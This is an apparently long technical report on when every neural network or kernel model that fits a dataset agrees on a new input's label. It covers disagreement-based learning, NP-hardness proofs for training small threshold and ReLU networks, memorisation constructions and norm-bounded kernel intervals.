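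The routine itself may be intractable. For linear classifiers, minimising the number of errors on B is the same NP-hard problem that arises with noisy labels. Dasgupta and colleagues note that a support vector machine can handle the two sets easily because it minimises a smoother penalty than the number of errors, but their guarantees do not cover that substitute.

Selective classification uses the same two fits to decide when to answer. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied classifiers that may abstain but must never be wrong when they answer. As Hanneke explains, they found that the best such classifier answers only outside the disagreement region. If two hypotheses that fit the data disagree on x, either could be the correct rule, so any answer might be wrong. The largest share of inputs it can answer is therefore one minus the probability of the disagreement region. This assumes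 that the labels have no noise and that the correct rule belongs to the class.

Even with a fast fitting routine, this classifier may rarely answer. Suppose all inputs lie on a circle, and every example so far is negative. For any new point on the circle, some line separates that point from all the others, so one linear classifier that fits the data labels it positive, while another labels everything negative. Two quick linear programs show that the point is undetermined, so the classifier abstains on every new point. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) cites a result by El-Yaniv and Wiener in which their strategy also selects no inputs, and avoids the problem by judging a single accurate hypothesis by its mistakes.

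*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses the star number to describe which classes have this problem. Take a hypothesis in the class and a set of inputs such that, for each input, some other hypothesis in the class disagrees with the first on that input but agrees on the rest of the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set. For thresholds it is 2, because only the closest input on each side of the threshold can change label alone. For linear classifiers in the plane it is infinite, as the circle shows. If the star number is a finite s, the number of abstentions over T random inputs grows at most like s·log T. If it is infinite, then for some input distributions the classifier's abstention rate does not fall towards zero.

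Cao and Krishnamurthy (2019), in *Disagreement-Based Combinatorial Pure Exploration*, apply the idea to choosing the best combination of items from noisy measurements. One of their examples is equivalent to assigning workers to jobs when the average value of each worker-job pair is unknown. The algorithm keeps the assignments that could still be best and measures a pair only if some of these assignments use it and others don't. Large problems have far too many assignments to list, so the algorithm uses a routine that returns the best assignment for any given set of values.

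The disagreement test searches weighted mixtures of assignments as well as the assignments themselves, so it is an outer relaxation. If the test returns "no disagreement", this proves that there is none. If it returns "disagreement", the disagreement may come only from a mixture that nearly qualifies. In that case, the algorithm takes some unnecessary measurements but still finds the right assignment.

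The test takes polynomial time, not counting the time spent in the routine. But the bound on the number of calls to the routine grows like K⁶/Δ⁴, where K is the number of pairs and Δ is the required precision. With 10 workers and 10 jobs, K is 100 and K⁶ is 10¹², far more than the 3.6 million possible assignments. For some other kinds of combination, such as choosing the best block of rows and columns in a table, the routine has to solve an NP-hard problem.

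### When the fitting routine is gradient descent

The usual fitting routine for neural networks is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Daskalakis and Golowich describe it as a heuristic that approximates an exact fitting routine. Because gradient descent can miss a network that fits, the two-fit test can use it to prove that an input is undetermined, but not that it is settled. The same limit applies to any search of an inner restriction.

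The harm from missing a network that fits the data depends on the algorithm using the search. Selective sampling only skips a label that would have been informative. A classifier that must never be wrong gives an answer when it should have abstained. If the search finds nothing that fits with x labeled positive, the algorithm of Dasgupta and colleagues records x as negative and requires every later hypothesis to agree, so one failed search can permanently rule out the best hypothesis.

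Cao and Krishnamurthy's test avoids this harm because its only errors are reports of disagreement where there is none. A neural-network version would need a fitting routine that never misses a fit, even if it sometimes reports one that does not exist.

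## How hard is it for a small neural network, even with one fitting network in hand?

The problem is NP-hard even for a network with only two hidden units. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) proved that deciding whether such a network can fit a list of labelled examples is NP-complete. A method that returns the label of every input on which all fitting networks agree would also solve this fitting problem, so finding those labels is at least as hard.

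But someone who asks about a trained network already has one that fits the data. A short extension of the proof shows that having this network doesn't help, which the theorem alone doesn't establish.

### Fitting two hidden units

The network takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and passes all of them to each of two hidden threshold units. A threshold unit is on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its threshold, and off otherwise. The output unit is a third threshold unit, which takes the outputs of the two hidden units. Suppose for now that it computes AND, so the network labels an input positive exactly when both hidden units are on.

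Blum and Rivest start from set splitting, a problem already known to be NP-complete. Given a finite set and a collection of its subsets, it asks whether the elements can go into two groups so that no subset lies entirely in one group. Their proof gives each element one input coordinate and creates these training examples:

- The origin, where every coordinate is 0, is positive.
- For each element, the input with a 1 in that coordinate only is negative.
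- For each subset, the input with a 1 for each of its elements and 0 elsewhere (the subset's indicator) is positive.

For three elements and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the positive examples are 000, 110 and 011, and the negative examples are 100, 010 and 001. Putting 1 and 3 in one group and 2 in the other splits both subsets.

Any such grouping gives a network that fits. Hidden unit 1 has weight −1 on the elements of group 1, weight n on all the others, and threshold −0.5. Hidden unit 2 is the same with the groups swapped. At the origin both sums are 0, so both units are on. At the input for a single element of group 1, unit 1 has sum −1 and is off, so the label is negative. The same holds for unit 2 and group 2. Each subset has at least one element outside group 1, which adds n to unit 1's sum, and at most n − 1 elements in group 1, which subtract 1 each. The sum is therefore at least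 1, and unit 1 is on. Unit 2 is on for the same reason, so the subset's indicator is labeled positive.

Conversely, any network that fits gives a grouping. Each single-element input is negative, so at least one hidden unit is off there. The element goes in group 1 if unit 1 is off, and in group 2 otherwise. Suppose some subset lies entirely in group 1. Unit 1 is on at the origin, where its sum is 0, so its threshold t is below 0. It is off at each element of the subset, so each of those weights is at most t. Their total is also at most t, because the weights are all negative. Unit 1 is therefore off at the subset's indicator, which contradicts the indicator's positive label. The same argument rules out a subset inside group 2.

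A fast method for fitting these networks would therefore solve set splitting quickly. The fitting problem is also in NP, because threshold units on 0/1 inputs need weights of at most about n log n bits, so a fitting network is a short certificate.

### Freeing the output unit

In the full problem, training also chooses the output unit's weights. The output unit is a threshold unit whose inputs are two on/off hidden units, so it cannot compute "exactly one is on", but it can compute OR, copy one hidden unit or ignore both. Blum and Rivest exclude these options by adding three coordinates and six examples. In the new coordinates, 101 and 011 are positive, and 100, 010, 001 and 111 are negative. The original coordinates are 0 in these examples, and the new ones are 0 in all the earlier examples.

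Counting the origin, there are now three positives in the new coordinates. Any two of them have the same midpoint as some pair of negatives. For example, the midpoint of 101 and 011 is also the midpoint of 001 and 111. A hyperplane with all four negatives on one side can therefore have at most one positive on the other. This rules out an output that depends on one hidden unit. It also rules out an OR-type output, in which the hidden units have the same on/off states for all the negatives. The negatives would then all lie on the same side of each hyperplane, so the two hyperplanes could cut off at most two of the three positives.

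The only remaining possibility is that the output is positive for exactly one combination of hidden units being on or off. Reversing hidden units where necessary turns this function into AND. Networks built from a grouping can still fit the six new examples if unit 1 has weights 1, 1 and −1 on the new coordinates and unit 2 has weights −1, −1 and 1.

### Starting from a network that fits

Blum and Rivest did not consider the case where a fitting network is already known. This report extends their proof to that case below, with an argument short enough to check by hand.

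The proof starts from satisfiability, an NP-complete problem. A formula is a list of clauses, each clause is a list of literals, and each literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause.

Given a formula, take as elements all its variables and their negations, plus z, not-z and s. The subsets are:

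- for each clause, its literals together with z and s
- for each variable v, including z, the pair {v, not-v}

Blum and Rivest's construction turns these into training examples. The query x is the indicator of {not-z, s}, which is not among them.

One fitting network is easy to find. Its grouping has s and not-z in group 1 and z in group 2, and for every other variable v, it has v in group 1 and not-v in group 2. This splits each pair, and it splits each clause's subset because z and s are in different groups, so the resulting network fits the data. It labels x negative because both elements of {not-z, s} are in group 1. The grouping does not depend on the clauses, so this network contains no information about whether they can all be satisfied.

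Suppose some other network fits the data and labels x positive. It then also fits the dataset with x added as a positive example, so it gives a grouping that splits {not-z, s} as well. Since z and not-z are in different groups, z must be in the same group as s. Each clause's subset must therefore contain a literal from the opposite group. Set every literal in that group to true. Each pair is split, so exactly one of v and not-v is true. Every clause also has a true literal, so the formula is satisfiable.

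Conversely, given any assignment that satisfies the formula, we can put the true literals and not-z in one group and the false literals, z and s in the other. This splits every subset and also {not-z, s}, which gives a fitting network that labels x positive. So x is undetermined exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and deciding whether x is undetermined remains NP-complete even when a fitting network is given.

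The smallest example has one variable, a, and one clause, (a). There are five inputs (s, z, not-z, a and not-a) and nine training examples. The network in hand uses the groups {s, not-z, a} and {z, not-a}. The disagreeing network uses {s, z, not-a} and {not-z, a}. In both networks, each hidden unit has a threshold of −0.5, a weight of −1 on each input in its own group and a weight of 5 on each input in the other. The table gives the sums for units 1 and 2, and the label is positive when both sums exceed −0.5.

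| Coordinates equal to 1 | Required label | Network in hand | Disagreeing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | + | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| s | − | −1, 5 | −1, 5 |
| z | − | 5, −1 | −1, 5 |
| not-z | − | −1, 5 | 5, −1 |
| a | − | −1, 5 | 5, −1 |
| not-a | − | 5, −1 | −1, 5 |
| a, z, s | + | 3, 9 | 3, 9 |
| a, not-a | + | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| z, not-z | + | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| not-z, s (the query x) | none | −2, 10: negative | 4, 4: positive |

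Adding the clause (not-a) makes the formula unsatisfiable and introduces a tenth example, the indicator of {not-a, z, s}, labelled positive. The network in hand still fits, with sums of 9 and 3. The disagreeing network has sums of −3 and 15, so it gets the new example wrong.

No other network can replace it, because every fitting network now labels x negative. Suppose instead that one labels x positive, and call the hidden unit that is off at s unit 1. If unit 1 were also off at not-z, it would be off at x, so unit 2 must be off at not-z. Unit 2 then cannot be off at z, because {z, not-z} is positive, so unit 1 is off at z. Since unit 1 is off at both s and z, it cannot be off at a or at not-a without getting one of the clause examples wrong. Unit 2 must therefore be off at both a and not-a, so it is off at {a, not-a}, which contradicts that example's positive label.

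This proof of agreement is short because the formula is tiny. In general, proving that x is settled amounts to proving that a formula is unsatisfiable, so deciding whether an input is settled is coNP-complete. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe, then under any quickly checkable proof system, some settled inputs have no proof of polynomial length. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, by contrast, a proof never needs more than d + 1 training examples.

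### Restricting the weights or changing the output

Blum and Rivest found that fitting stays NP-complete if every weight must be 1 or −1, and if the two hidden units can differ only in their thresholds. It is also NP-complete for networks with more hidden units and an AND output, as long as the number of hidden units is at most polynomial in n.

If the output instead computes XOR, which is positive when exactly one hidden unit is on, fitting is NP-complete when inputs can take three values. However, every XOR network is also a linear classifier on the inputs and products of two inputs, which gives a useful outer relaxation. A hidden unit is on when its weighted sum minus its threshold is positive, so exactly one unit is on when the two differences have opposite signs and their product is negative. Multiplying out this product gives a weighted sum of the inputs and products of two inputs.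 Two linear programs can test whether all such classifiers that fit the data agree on x. If they do, every fitting XOR network agrees too.

The same trick does not work for AND. Tiegel (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, cites a proof that some AND networks with two hidden units on 0/1 inputs can be described this way only by a polynomial whose degree grows in proportion to n. At that degree, the list of products would be exponentially long.

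### Continuous activations and ReLU

Hardness depends on the activation function and on which quantities can grow. The table shows how hard exact fitting is for networks with one hidden layer. In the ReLU rows, the network's output is the sum of the hidden units' outputs, each multiplied by 1 or −1, and it must match real-valued labels exactly.

| Hidden units | Fixed | Growing | Exact fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
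| two threshold or saturated linear units, threshold output | number of units | number of 0/1 inputs | NP-complete |
| one ReLU | number of units | number of inputs | polynomial time |
| two or more ReLUs | number of units | number of inputs | NP-hard |
| ReLUs | number of inputs, at two or more | number of units | NP-hard |
| ReLUs | both | only the number of examples | polynomial time |

A saturated linear unit outputs 0 for negative sums, the sum itself between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, proved that deciding whether two such units with a threshold output can fit the data is NP-complete. Because these units can output values between 0 and 1, the positive region can have a third boundary, whose weights are the sum of the weights of the other two. A fitting network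 may then sort the elements into three groups instead of two. The paper shows that the third group can always be divided between the other two without leaving any subset in one group, so a fitting network still gives a solution to the set splitting problem. The NP-completeness result holds even if every weight is −2, −1 or 1. When the number of inputs is fixed, fitting takes polynomial time.

They could not extend the proof to the standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), but conjectured that the fitting problem is hard there too. No hardness theorem can cover all smooth activations, because earlier work constructed artificial sigmoid-like functions with which a small network can fit any dataset. The fitting problem is then trivial, since the answer is always yes. Every new input is also undetermined, because the network can fit the data along with either label for that input.

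*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) points out that hardness for ReLU networks does not follow directly from Blum and Rivest's result. It proves that fitting a sum of two ReLUs is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists. Finding an exact fit with one ReLU is a linear program, because each example with a positive label gives an equation and each example with label 0 requires the sum before the ReLU to be at most 0. With two ReLUs, one must also choose which units are active on which examples, and the number of choices can be exponential. Small changes to the network can require a new proof. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) notes that its theorem for a sum of two ReLUs neither implies nor follows from a similar theorem for networks whose output is also a ReLU.

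All these proofs need many input dimensions. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2024) shows that two are enough for hardness if the number of ReLUs can grow. The proof starts from the problem of finding an assignment that makes exactly one variable true in each three-variable clause. It builds the network's output from ridges, which are long strips of height 1 on a flat plane of height 0. Each ridge takes four ReLUs, and fitting the training points uses every available ReLU.

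Each variable has one ridge that runs in one of two directions, for "true" or "false". Each clause has one ridge that runs in one of three directions, one for each of its variables. Wherever a clause's ridge for v would cross the ridge for "v is false", a training point requires the value 1. Two ridges there would give 2 and none would give 0, so exactly one must pass through. A clause's ridge therefore runs in the direction for v exactly when v is true, so each clause has exactly one true variable. One of Froese and Hertrich's illustrations, with three clauses and five variables, takes 32 ReLUs and 279 training points.

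A fitting network doesn't help in this case either, by another argument worked out for this report. We add a variable t to the formula and require that exactly one of a, b, c and t is true for every original clause (a, b, c). With two new variables u and w for each clause, we can write this requirement as the three-variable clauses (a, b, u), (u, w, p) and (w, c, t). The variable p must be false, which the clauses (f, p, q), (f, p, r) and (f, q, r) guarantee, since they can all hold only if f is true and p, q and r are false. Making t, f and every u true and everything else false satisfies all the clauses and gives a network that fits.

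A solution with t false exists exactly when the original formula has a solution. The input to test is a point on the ridge for "t is false", a short distance from where t's two possible ridges cross, so that no other ridge passes through it. The known network outputs 0 there, and any fitting network for a solution with t false outputs 1. Deciding whether some fitting network gives a different output at that point is therefore NP-hard.

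Froese and Hertrich also prove a lower bound for four ReLUs as the number of inputs, d, grows. Assuming that satisfiability with three literals per clause takes exponential time, any algorithm's running time must grow as the number of examples raised to a power at least proportional to d. The same holds for two threshold units.

Training a network with one hidden layer and one output takes polynomial time if the numbers of units and inputs are fixed. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, extend this to deeper networks of constant size in which each hidden unit feeds at most one other unit. They call the general case of constant-size ReLU networks a prominent open question. These results treat weights as real numbers. For weights of limited bit length, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, show that training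 deep ReLU networks is NP-complete.

Finding the smallest sufficient number of hidden units is also hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard for every fixed number of inputs, even one.

### Why people can train networks anyway

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so these theorems are consistent with engineers fitting neural networks to data every day. The datasets in the proofs encode logical formulas, and ordinary datasets may not resemble them.

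The theorems also apply to networks whose size is fixed in advance, but engineers can use a larger network if a small one fails to fit. DasGupta and colleagues say that their hardness result does not apply to methods that adapt the architecture to the data, and Blum and Rivest note that a different network or input encoding might make a hard training problem easy. Froese and Hertrich point out that an exact fit always exists when the network has at least as many ReLUs as there are training examples.

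But a larger network also changes which inputs are settled. In the example with ten training examples, x is settled as negative for two hidden units with an AND output. With three hidden units, the elements can go into three groups: {s, z}, {not-z, a} and {not-a}. No subset lies entirely in one group, and neither does {not-z, s}. With the same weights as before (−1 on a unit's own group and 5 elsewhere), this network fits all ten examples and labels x positive. Adding a third unit that is always on to the original network gives another three-unit network that fits the examples but labels x negative, so x is now undetermined. Successfully training the larger network therefore doesn't show whether x was settled for the smaller one.

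Everyday experience of training is mostly about finding a network that fits the data. In the construction from satisfiability, that task is trivial, and the hard part is finding a network that also labels x positive.

### Hardness on random data

To find out whether typical datasets are hard, researchers usually study learning, where an algorithm sees random inputs from some distribution, labeled by a hidden network, and must predict the labels of new inputs. Daskalakis and Golowich showed that a fast yes-or-no test of fit would make learning fast too. Their method runs the test on random samples with some labels flipped. So if learning is hard for some distribution, a fast test must fail on some such datasets, which are not built to encode formulas.

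For the AND network with two hidden units, the evidence of hardness depends on what the algorithm may output. The network's positive region is an intersection of two halfspaces, one for each hidden unit. Tiegel reports that learning this class is NP-hard for an algorithm that must output an intersection of halfspaces, even if the output can use any constant number of halfspaces. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) cites a proof by Khot and Saket that even doing slightly better than guessing is hard under a similar restriction.

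These results still allow contrived input distributions. For example, DasGupta and colleagues turn their theorem into a learning result by drawing inputs uniformly from the examples in their proof and requiring an error rate so low that the learner must fit every example. According to Tiegel, if the algorithm can output any predictor, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for two halfspaces under arbitrary input distributions or has evidence that none exists.

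There is evidence that the problem is hard for networks with more hidden units. Tiegel shows that learning an intersection of k halfspaces in N dimensions takes more than polynomial time once k grows faster than log log N, which is still below 5 when N is a million. This is true even if the predictor only has to do slightly better than guessing. Tiegel assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid take exponential time, even on a quantum computer. Much of modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of such problems.

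The proof uses data that look like random noise in every direction except one. Along that hidden direction, the positives and negatives lie in alternating thin layers. Their averages, variances and other simple statistics match those of noise, so an algorithm cannot use them to find the direction. However, Tiegel notes that the hard examples can be solved in time N to a power proportional to k, so they give no evidence that the problem is hard for two halfspaces.

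*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) proves hardness for any number of halfspaces that grows, however slowly, but it needs an assumption that Tiegel considers less standard.

Learning remains hard with random weights if the inputs can be arbitrary. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, Daniely and Vardi (2020) showed that, under their assumptions, no efficient algorithm learns most networks with one hidden layer and normally or uniformly distributed weights on every input distribution. Large networks can be hard to learn even when the inputs are random. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for Gaussian inputs and ReLU networks whose number of hidden units is polynomial in the number of inputs, again assuming that short-vector problems are hard.

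Adding random noise to a hard case sometimes makes it easy, but *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) shows that some networks with one hidden layer and a ReLU at the output stay hard after small random changes to both the weights and the inputs. The paper leaves open whether this also holds for networks without the output ReLU, which are more common.

Small networks on well-behaved inputs are easier to learn:

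- For two halfspaces, *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (2025) says that polynomial-time algorithms exist for Gaussian inputs and for the wider family of log-concave distributions. It adds an algorithm for another family of distributions, provided that no input lies too close to a boundary.
- For a constant number of ReLUs in one hidden layer, *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) cites an efficient algorithm for Gaussian inputs.
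- For k halfspaces with a margin around the boundary, *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of inputs when k, the margin and the target error are fixed. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) improves on earlier algorithms, which took exponential time when the number of halfspaces was large and the margin small.

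These algorithms guarantee a low error rate, which is a weaker requirement than deciding whether a given input is settled. A predictor that is right on 99% of inputs may be wrong on the given one. It may also lie outside the class, in which case it can't serve as the disagreeing network. Fast learning on Gaussian inputs therefore doesn't establish how hard it is to decide, on the same data, whether every fitting network agrees.

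## When is the answer almost always yes?

For the two-unit network with an AND output, one extra hidden unit was enough to make a settled input undetermined. With ReLU networks, three extra hidden units make every new input undetermined, because they can change a network's label on any one new input without changing its output on any training example.

### A bump made of three units

Let f be a ReLU network with one hidden layer that fits the data, and let x be an input outside the training set. Choose a direction u of length 1 for which u·x differs from u·xᵢ for every training input xᵢ. Almost any direction works, because xᵢ rules out only the directions perpendicular to x − xᵢ. Then choose a width δ smaller than every gap |u·x − u·xᵢ|. If t = u·z − u·x is the position of an input z relative to x along u, the bump is

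b(z) = [max(0, t + δ) − 2·max(0, t) + max(0, t − δ)] / δ

The function b rises from 0 at t = −δ to 1 at t = 0, falls back to 0 at t = δ and is 0 everywhere else, so it is 1 at x and 0 at every training input. The network f(z) + c·b(z) has three more hidden units than f, fits the data equally well and outputs f(x) + c at x. Since c can be any number, such a network can give x either label.

For example, take the earlier training set on a line, with negatives at 0 and 2 and positives at 5 and 7. The network max(0, z) − 3.5 fits it with one hidden unit and outputs 2.5 at 6, an input that every fitting threshold labels positive. A bump with δ = 0.5 and c = −5 turns it into

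max(0, z) − 3.5 − 10·max(0, z − 5.5) + 20·max(0, z − 6) − 10·max(0, z − 6.5)

This network outputs −2.5 at 6 and still gives −3.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 3.5 on the training inputs.

In a deeper network, the three units go in the first hidden layer. One extra unit in the second hidden layer combines their outputs into the bump b(z), and one in each later hidden layer copies it forward. A ReLU leaves b(z) unchanged because it is never negative. The output layer then adds c·b(z). The new units have no connections to the old ones. A network with ten hidden layers needs 12 extra units.

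If a hyperplane separates x from all the training inputs, a single unit that is active only on x's side can change the label of x without changing the network's outputs on the training inputs.

The bump also changes the output on other inputs whose position along u is within δ of x's. But if inputs come from a smooth distribution, we can make the chance of an input falling in this region as close to zero as we like by shrinking δ. The disagreeing network then has practically the same accuracy as the original, and we will not be able to tell them apart by testing on held-out data.

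With more units, the change can also be confined to a small neighbourhood of x. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) uses such a construction to correct a trained network's mistakes. Its "support network" outputs 1 inside a region with flat sides and drops to 0 just outside it. This takes two units for each side, plus one in the next layer to combine them. A small box around x in d dimensions has 2d sides, so its support network needs 4d + 1 units.

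### What counts as a spare unit

Suppose the smallest one-hidden-layer ReLU network that fits the data has k units. In the class of networks with k + 3 or more units, every new input is undetermined. The question can be hard only for networks with k, k + 1 or k + 2 units. This is why Froese and Hertrich's construction has to leave no ReLU unused. Because finding k is NP-hard, it may also be difficult to tell whether a given class has enough extra units to guarantee that every new input is undetermined.

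A quick check sometimes finds spare hidden units. If two units are on for exactly the same training examples and their output weights have the same sign, they can be merged. Multiplying each unit's incoming weights and constant by the size of its output weight, then adding the results, gives a single unit with the same effect as the pair on every training example. Each merger frees one unit, and any unit that is off for the whole training set is also free. Once three units are free, the bump fits into the original architecture. If the check finds fewer than three, a different network that fits the data might still have room.

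### Networks that fit arbitrary labels

Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so the bump does not fit into them directly, and the evidence for them comes from experiments. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on images with randomly assigned labels. On CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, a network with about 1.6 million weights fitted all the random labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of them, although the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for the task.

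Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, at various rates, and the networks again fitted every version perfectly. If the training set is the images that kept their correct labels, a network trained on all the correct labels fits it, and so does one trained on the partly random labels. The two networks disagree on every image whose label changed, so each of those images is undetermined, without adding any units to the network.

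A network can predict a label correctly even when the training data don't determine it. The network that fitted random labels on CIFAR10 reached between 86% and 89% accuracy on new images when trained on the correct labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from such results that the learning algorithm does not have a simple class of models but generalises well anyway. The class also contains networks that fit the same data and predict badly, so good predictions must depend on which fitting network the training procedure picks.

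### How many weights memorisation takes

Zhang and colleagues give a short proof that n ReLUs in one hidden layer can fit any n examples with distinct inputs, a fact that Froese and Hertrich also use. In the proof, we choose a direction along which the inputs all have different positions, sort the inputs along it, and give each one a ReLU that switches on just before it. Each ReLU is off for all earlier inputs, so we can set the output weights one at a time, from first to last, without changing the outputs for earlier inputs. Because the ReLUs share one direction, the network has only 2n + d separate weights for inputs with d coordinates.

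A network with n + 1 hidden units can fit any labels on n + 1 distinct inputs, so it can fit the n training examples and still give any new input x any label. For the 50,000 CIFAR10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, such a network needs 102,354 weights. This result does not cover the smallest network in "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization", which had only 512 hidden units, but that network still fitted 99.3% of the random labels.

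Deep networks can memorise with far fewer weights if the inputs are not too close together. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) describes earlier constructions that memorise N examples with about N^(2/3) weights, and later ones that need about √N. A network can have fewer weights than examples because each weight can store many digits. In Yang and Yang's version, the network first projects the inputs onto a line. It then looks up two large whole numbers for the relevant block of examples, one whose digits encode the positions of the examples in that block and one whose digits encode their labels. Later layers extract these digits, find the matching position and output its label.

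The saving appears only for very large datasets. For 50,001 inputs the size of CIFAR10 images, scaled to lie within distance 1 of the origin and at least 0.01 apart, one choice of settings in Yang and Yang's theorem gives a network 22 units wide and 4,897 layers deep. It has about 2.4 million weights, more than 20 times as many as the simple construction. If inputs can be exponentially close together, the number of weights must grow in proportion to N, even with only two labels.

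*Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) found that the number of examples a network can fit in training depends on the data and nearly every part of the training routine, as well as its number of weights. It also found that networks often use their weights inefficiently.

The input x is undetermined if the class of networks can fit this one dataset with x labelled each way, even if it cannot memorise every possible dataset. A network too small to memorise random labels may still be able to do this, particularly when the correct labels follow a simple pattern that leaves some units free.

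### Limiting the size of the weights

Limiting the number of units makes the question informative only when the limit is very tight, and then the question can be NP-hard. An alternative is to allow any number of units but limit the size of their weights. The network must then also output specific values on the data, such as 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Otherwise, scaling down a network's output enough would bring it under any limit without changing its labels.

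A narrow bump needs large weights. We measure the size of a network's weights by the sum of their squares, excluding biases. We can double a ReLU's incoming weights and halve its output weight without changing the function, so we choose the scaling that minimizes the sum, which makes the incoming and output weights equal in size. With this scaling, a bump of height c and width δ adds 8c/δ to the sum, so halving the width doubles the amount added.

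When inputs are single numbers, a limit on the sum of squared weights can determine the label at an input even for networks of unlimited width. If a one-hidden-layer network outputs −1 at 0 and 2, 1 at 5 and 7, and zero or less at 6, its average slope is 0 between 0 and 2, 2/3 between 2 and 5, at most −1 between 5 and 6, and at least 1 between 6 and 7. These changes of slope add up to at least 2/3 + 5/3 + 2 = 13/3. The slope changes only where a unit switches on or off, and a total change of 13/3 requires a sum of squared weights of at least twice that, about 8.7. The smallest sum that allows a network to fit the four required outputs is about 2.7. So if the limit is between 2.7 and 8.6, every one-hidden-layer network that fits those outputs within the limit labels 6 positive.

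Ordinary training doesn't impose such a strict limit. Zhang and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. On CIFAR10, most of their networks still fitted the random labels, but a version of AlexNet no longer did. They also found that a smaller norm (the square root of such a sum) doesn't always mean better predictions. For a model of handwritten digits, changing how they prepared the images raised the smallest norm that fits from about 220 to 390 but halved the error on new digits.

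Another restriction is to require the label to stay constant within a fixed distance of every training input. This determines the label of every input within that distance, but many inputs farther away can still receive either label. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) constructs networks that meet this requirement with about d + √N weights, up to logarithmic factors, when the distance is small enough. If x is far enough from the training inputs, adding it as a training example with the opposite label then gives a disagreeing network.

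A third approach counts only the networks that training reaches. Liu and colleagues chose it because the full set of labellings that their image classifiers can fit is unreasonably large. But the restricted set was biased. On handwritten digits, it did not contain the correct labelling of the image pool at any training-set size they plotted.

### An exact answer for kernels

For kernel methods, limiting the norm of the functions gives an exact answer that is easy to compute. The functions in the class are weighted sums of the kernel similarities k(x, x′) between x and chosen inputs x′, and limits of such sums. Each function has a norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. The interpolant, s, is the function with the smallest norm among those with the required outputs on the training inputs. Computing it means solving n linear equations in n unknowns, where n is the number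 of training inputs.

How far another fitting function can depart from s at x depends on the power function

P(x) = √(k(x, x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ)

where K is the table of similarities between training inputs and kₓ lists their similarities to x. It is zero at the training inputs and grows as x becomes less like them. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, calculate what it costs to require a particular output v at x as well. The smallest squared norm rises from ‖s‖² to

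‖s‖² + (v − s(x))² / P(x)²

If B is the largest norm allowed, then v is possible exactly when this sum is at most B². The possible outputs at x are therefore all the values in the interval

s(x) ± P(x)·√(B² − ‖s‖²)

The label is settled exactly when the interval does not contain zero.

With one training example whose output is 1 and a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, let κ be the similarity of x to that example. Then s(x) = κ, ‖s‖ = 1 and P(x) = √(1 − κ²). If B = 1.25, the square root in the formula is 0.75, so the sign at x is settled as positive when κ > 0.75·√(1 − κ²), which simplifies to κ > 0.6.

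| Similarity κ | Possible outputs with B = 1.25 | Label | Smallest norm with output 1 | Smallest norm with output −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 to 0.75 | undetermined | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 to 1.15 | undetermined | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 1.20 | undetermined (borderline) | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 to 1.25 | settled, positive | 1.05 | 3.16 |

This works for a class with infinitely many dimensions because the possible functions form a convex set, meaning that any average of two functions that fit within the limit also fits within it. Networks of a fixed size lack this property, since averaging the weights of two fitting networks can give one that doesn't fit.

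Maddalena and colleagues also prove that a new training example never widens the interval, so a settled label stays settled as data accumulate, provided that the true function is within the limit. For training outputs with noise of known maximum size, Maddalena and colleagues give a wider interval that is simple to compute. This interval can be used to prove that a label is settled, but not that it is undetermined, because the interval may be wider than necessary. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) reports that later work found the tightest possible interval for this kind of noise.

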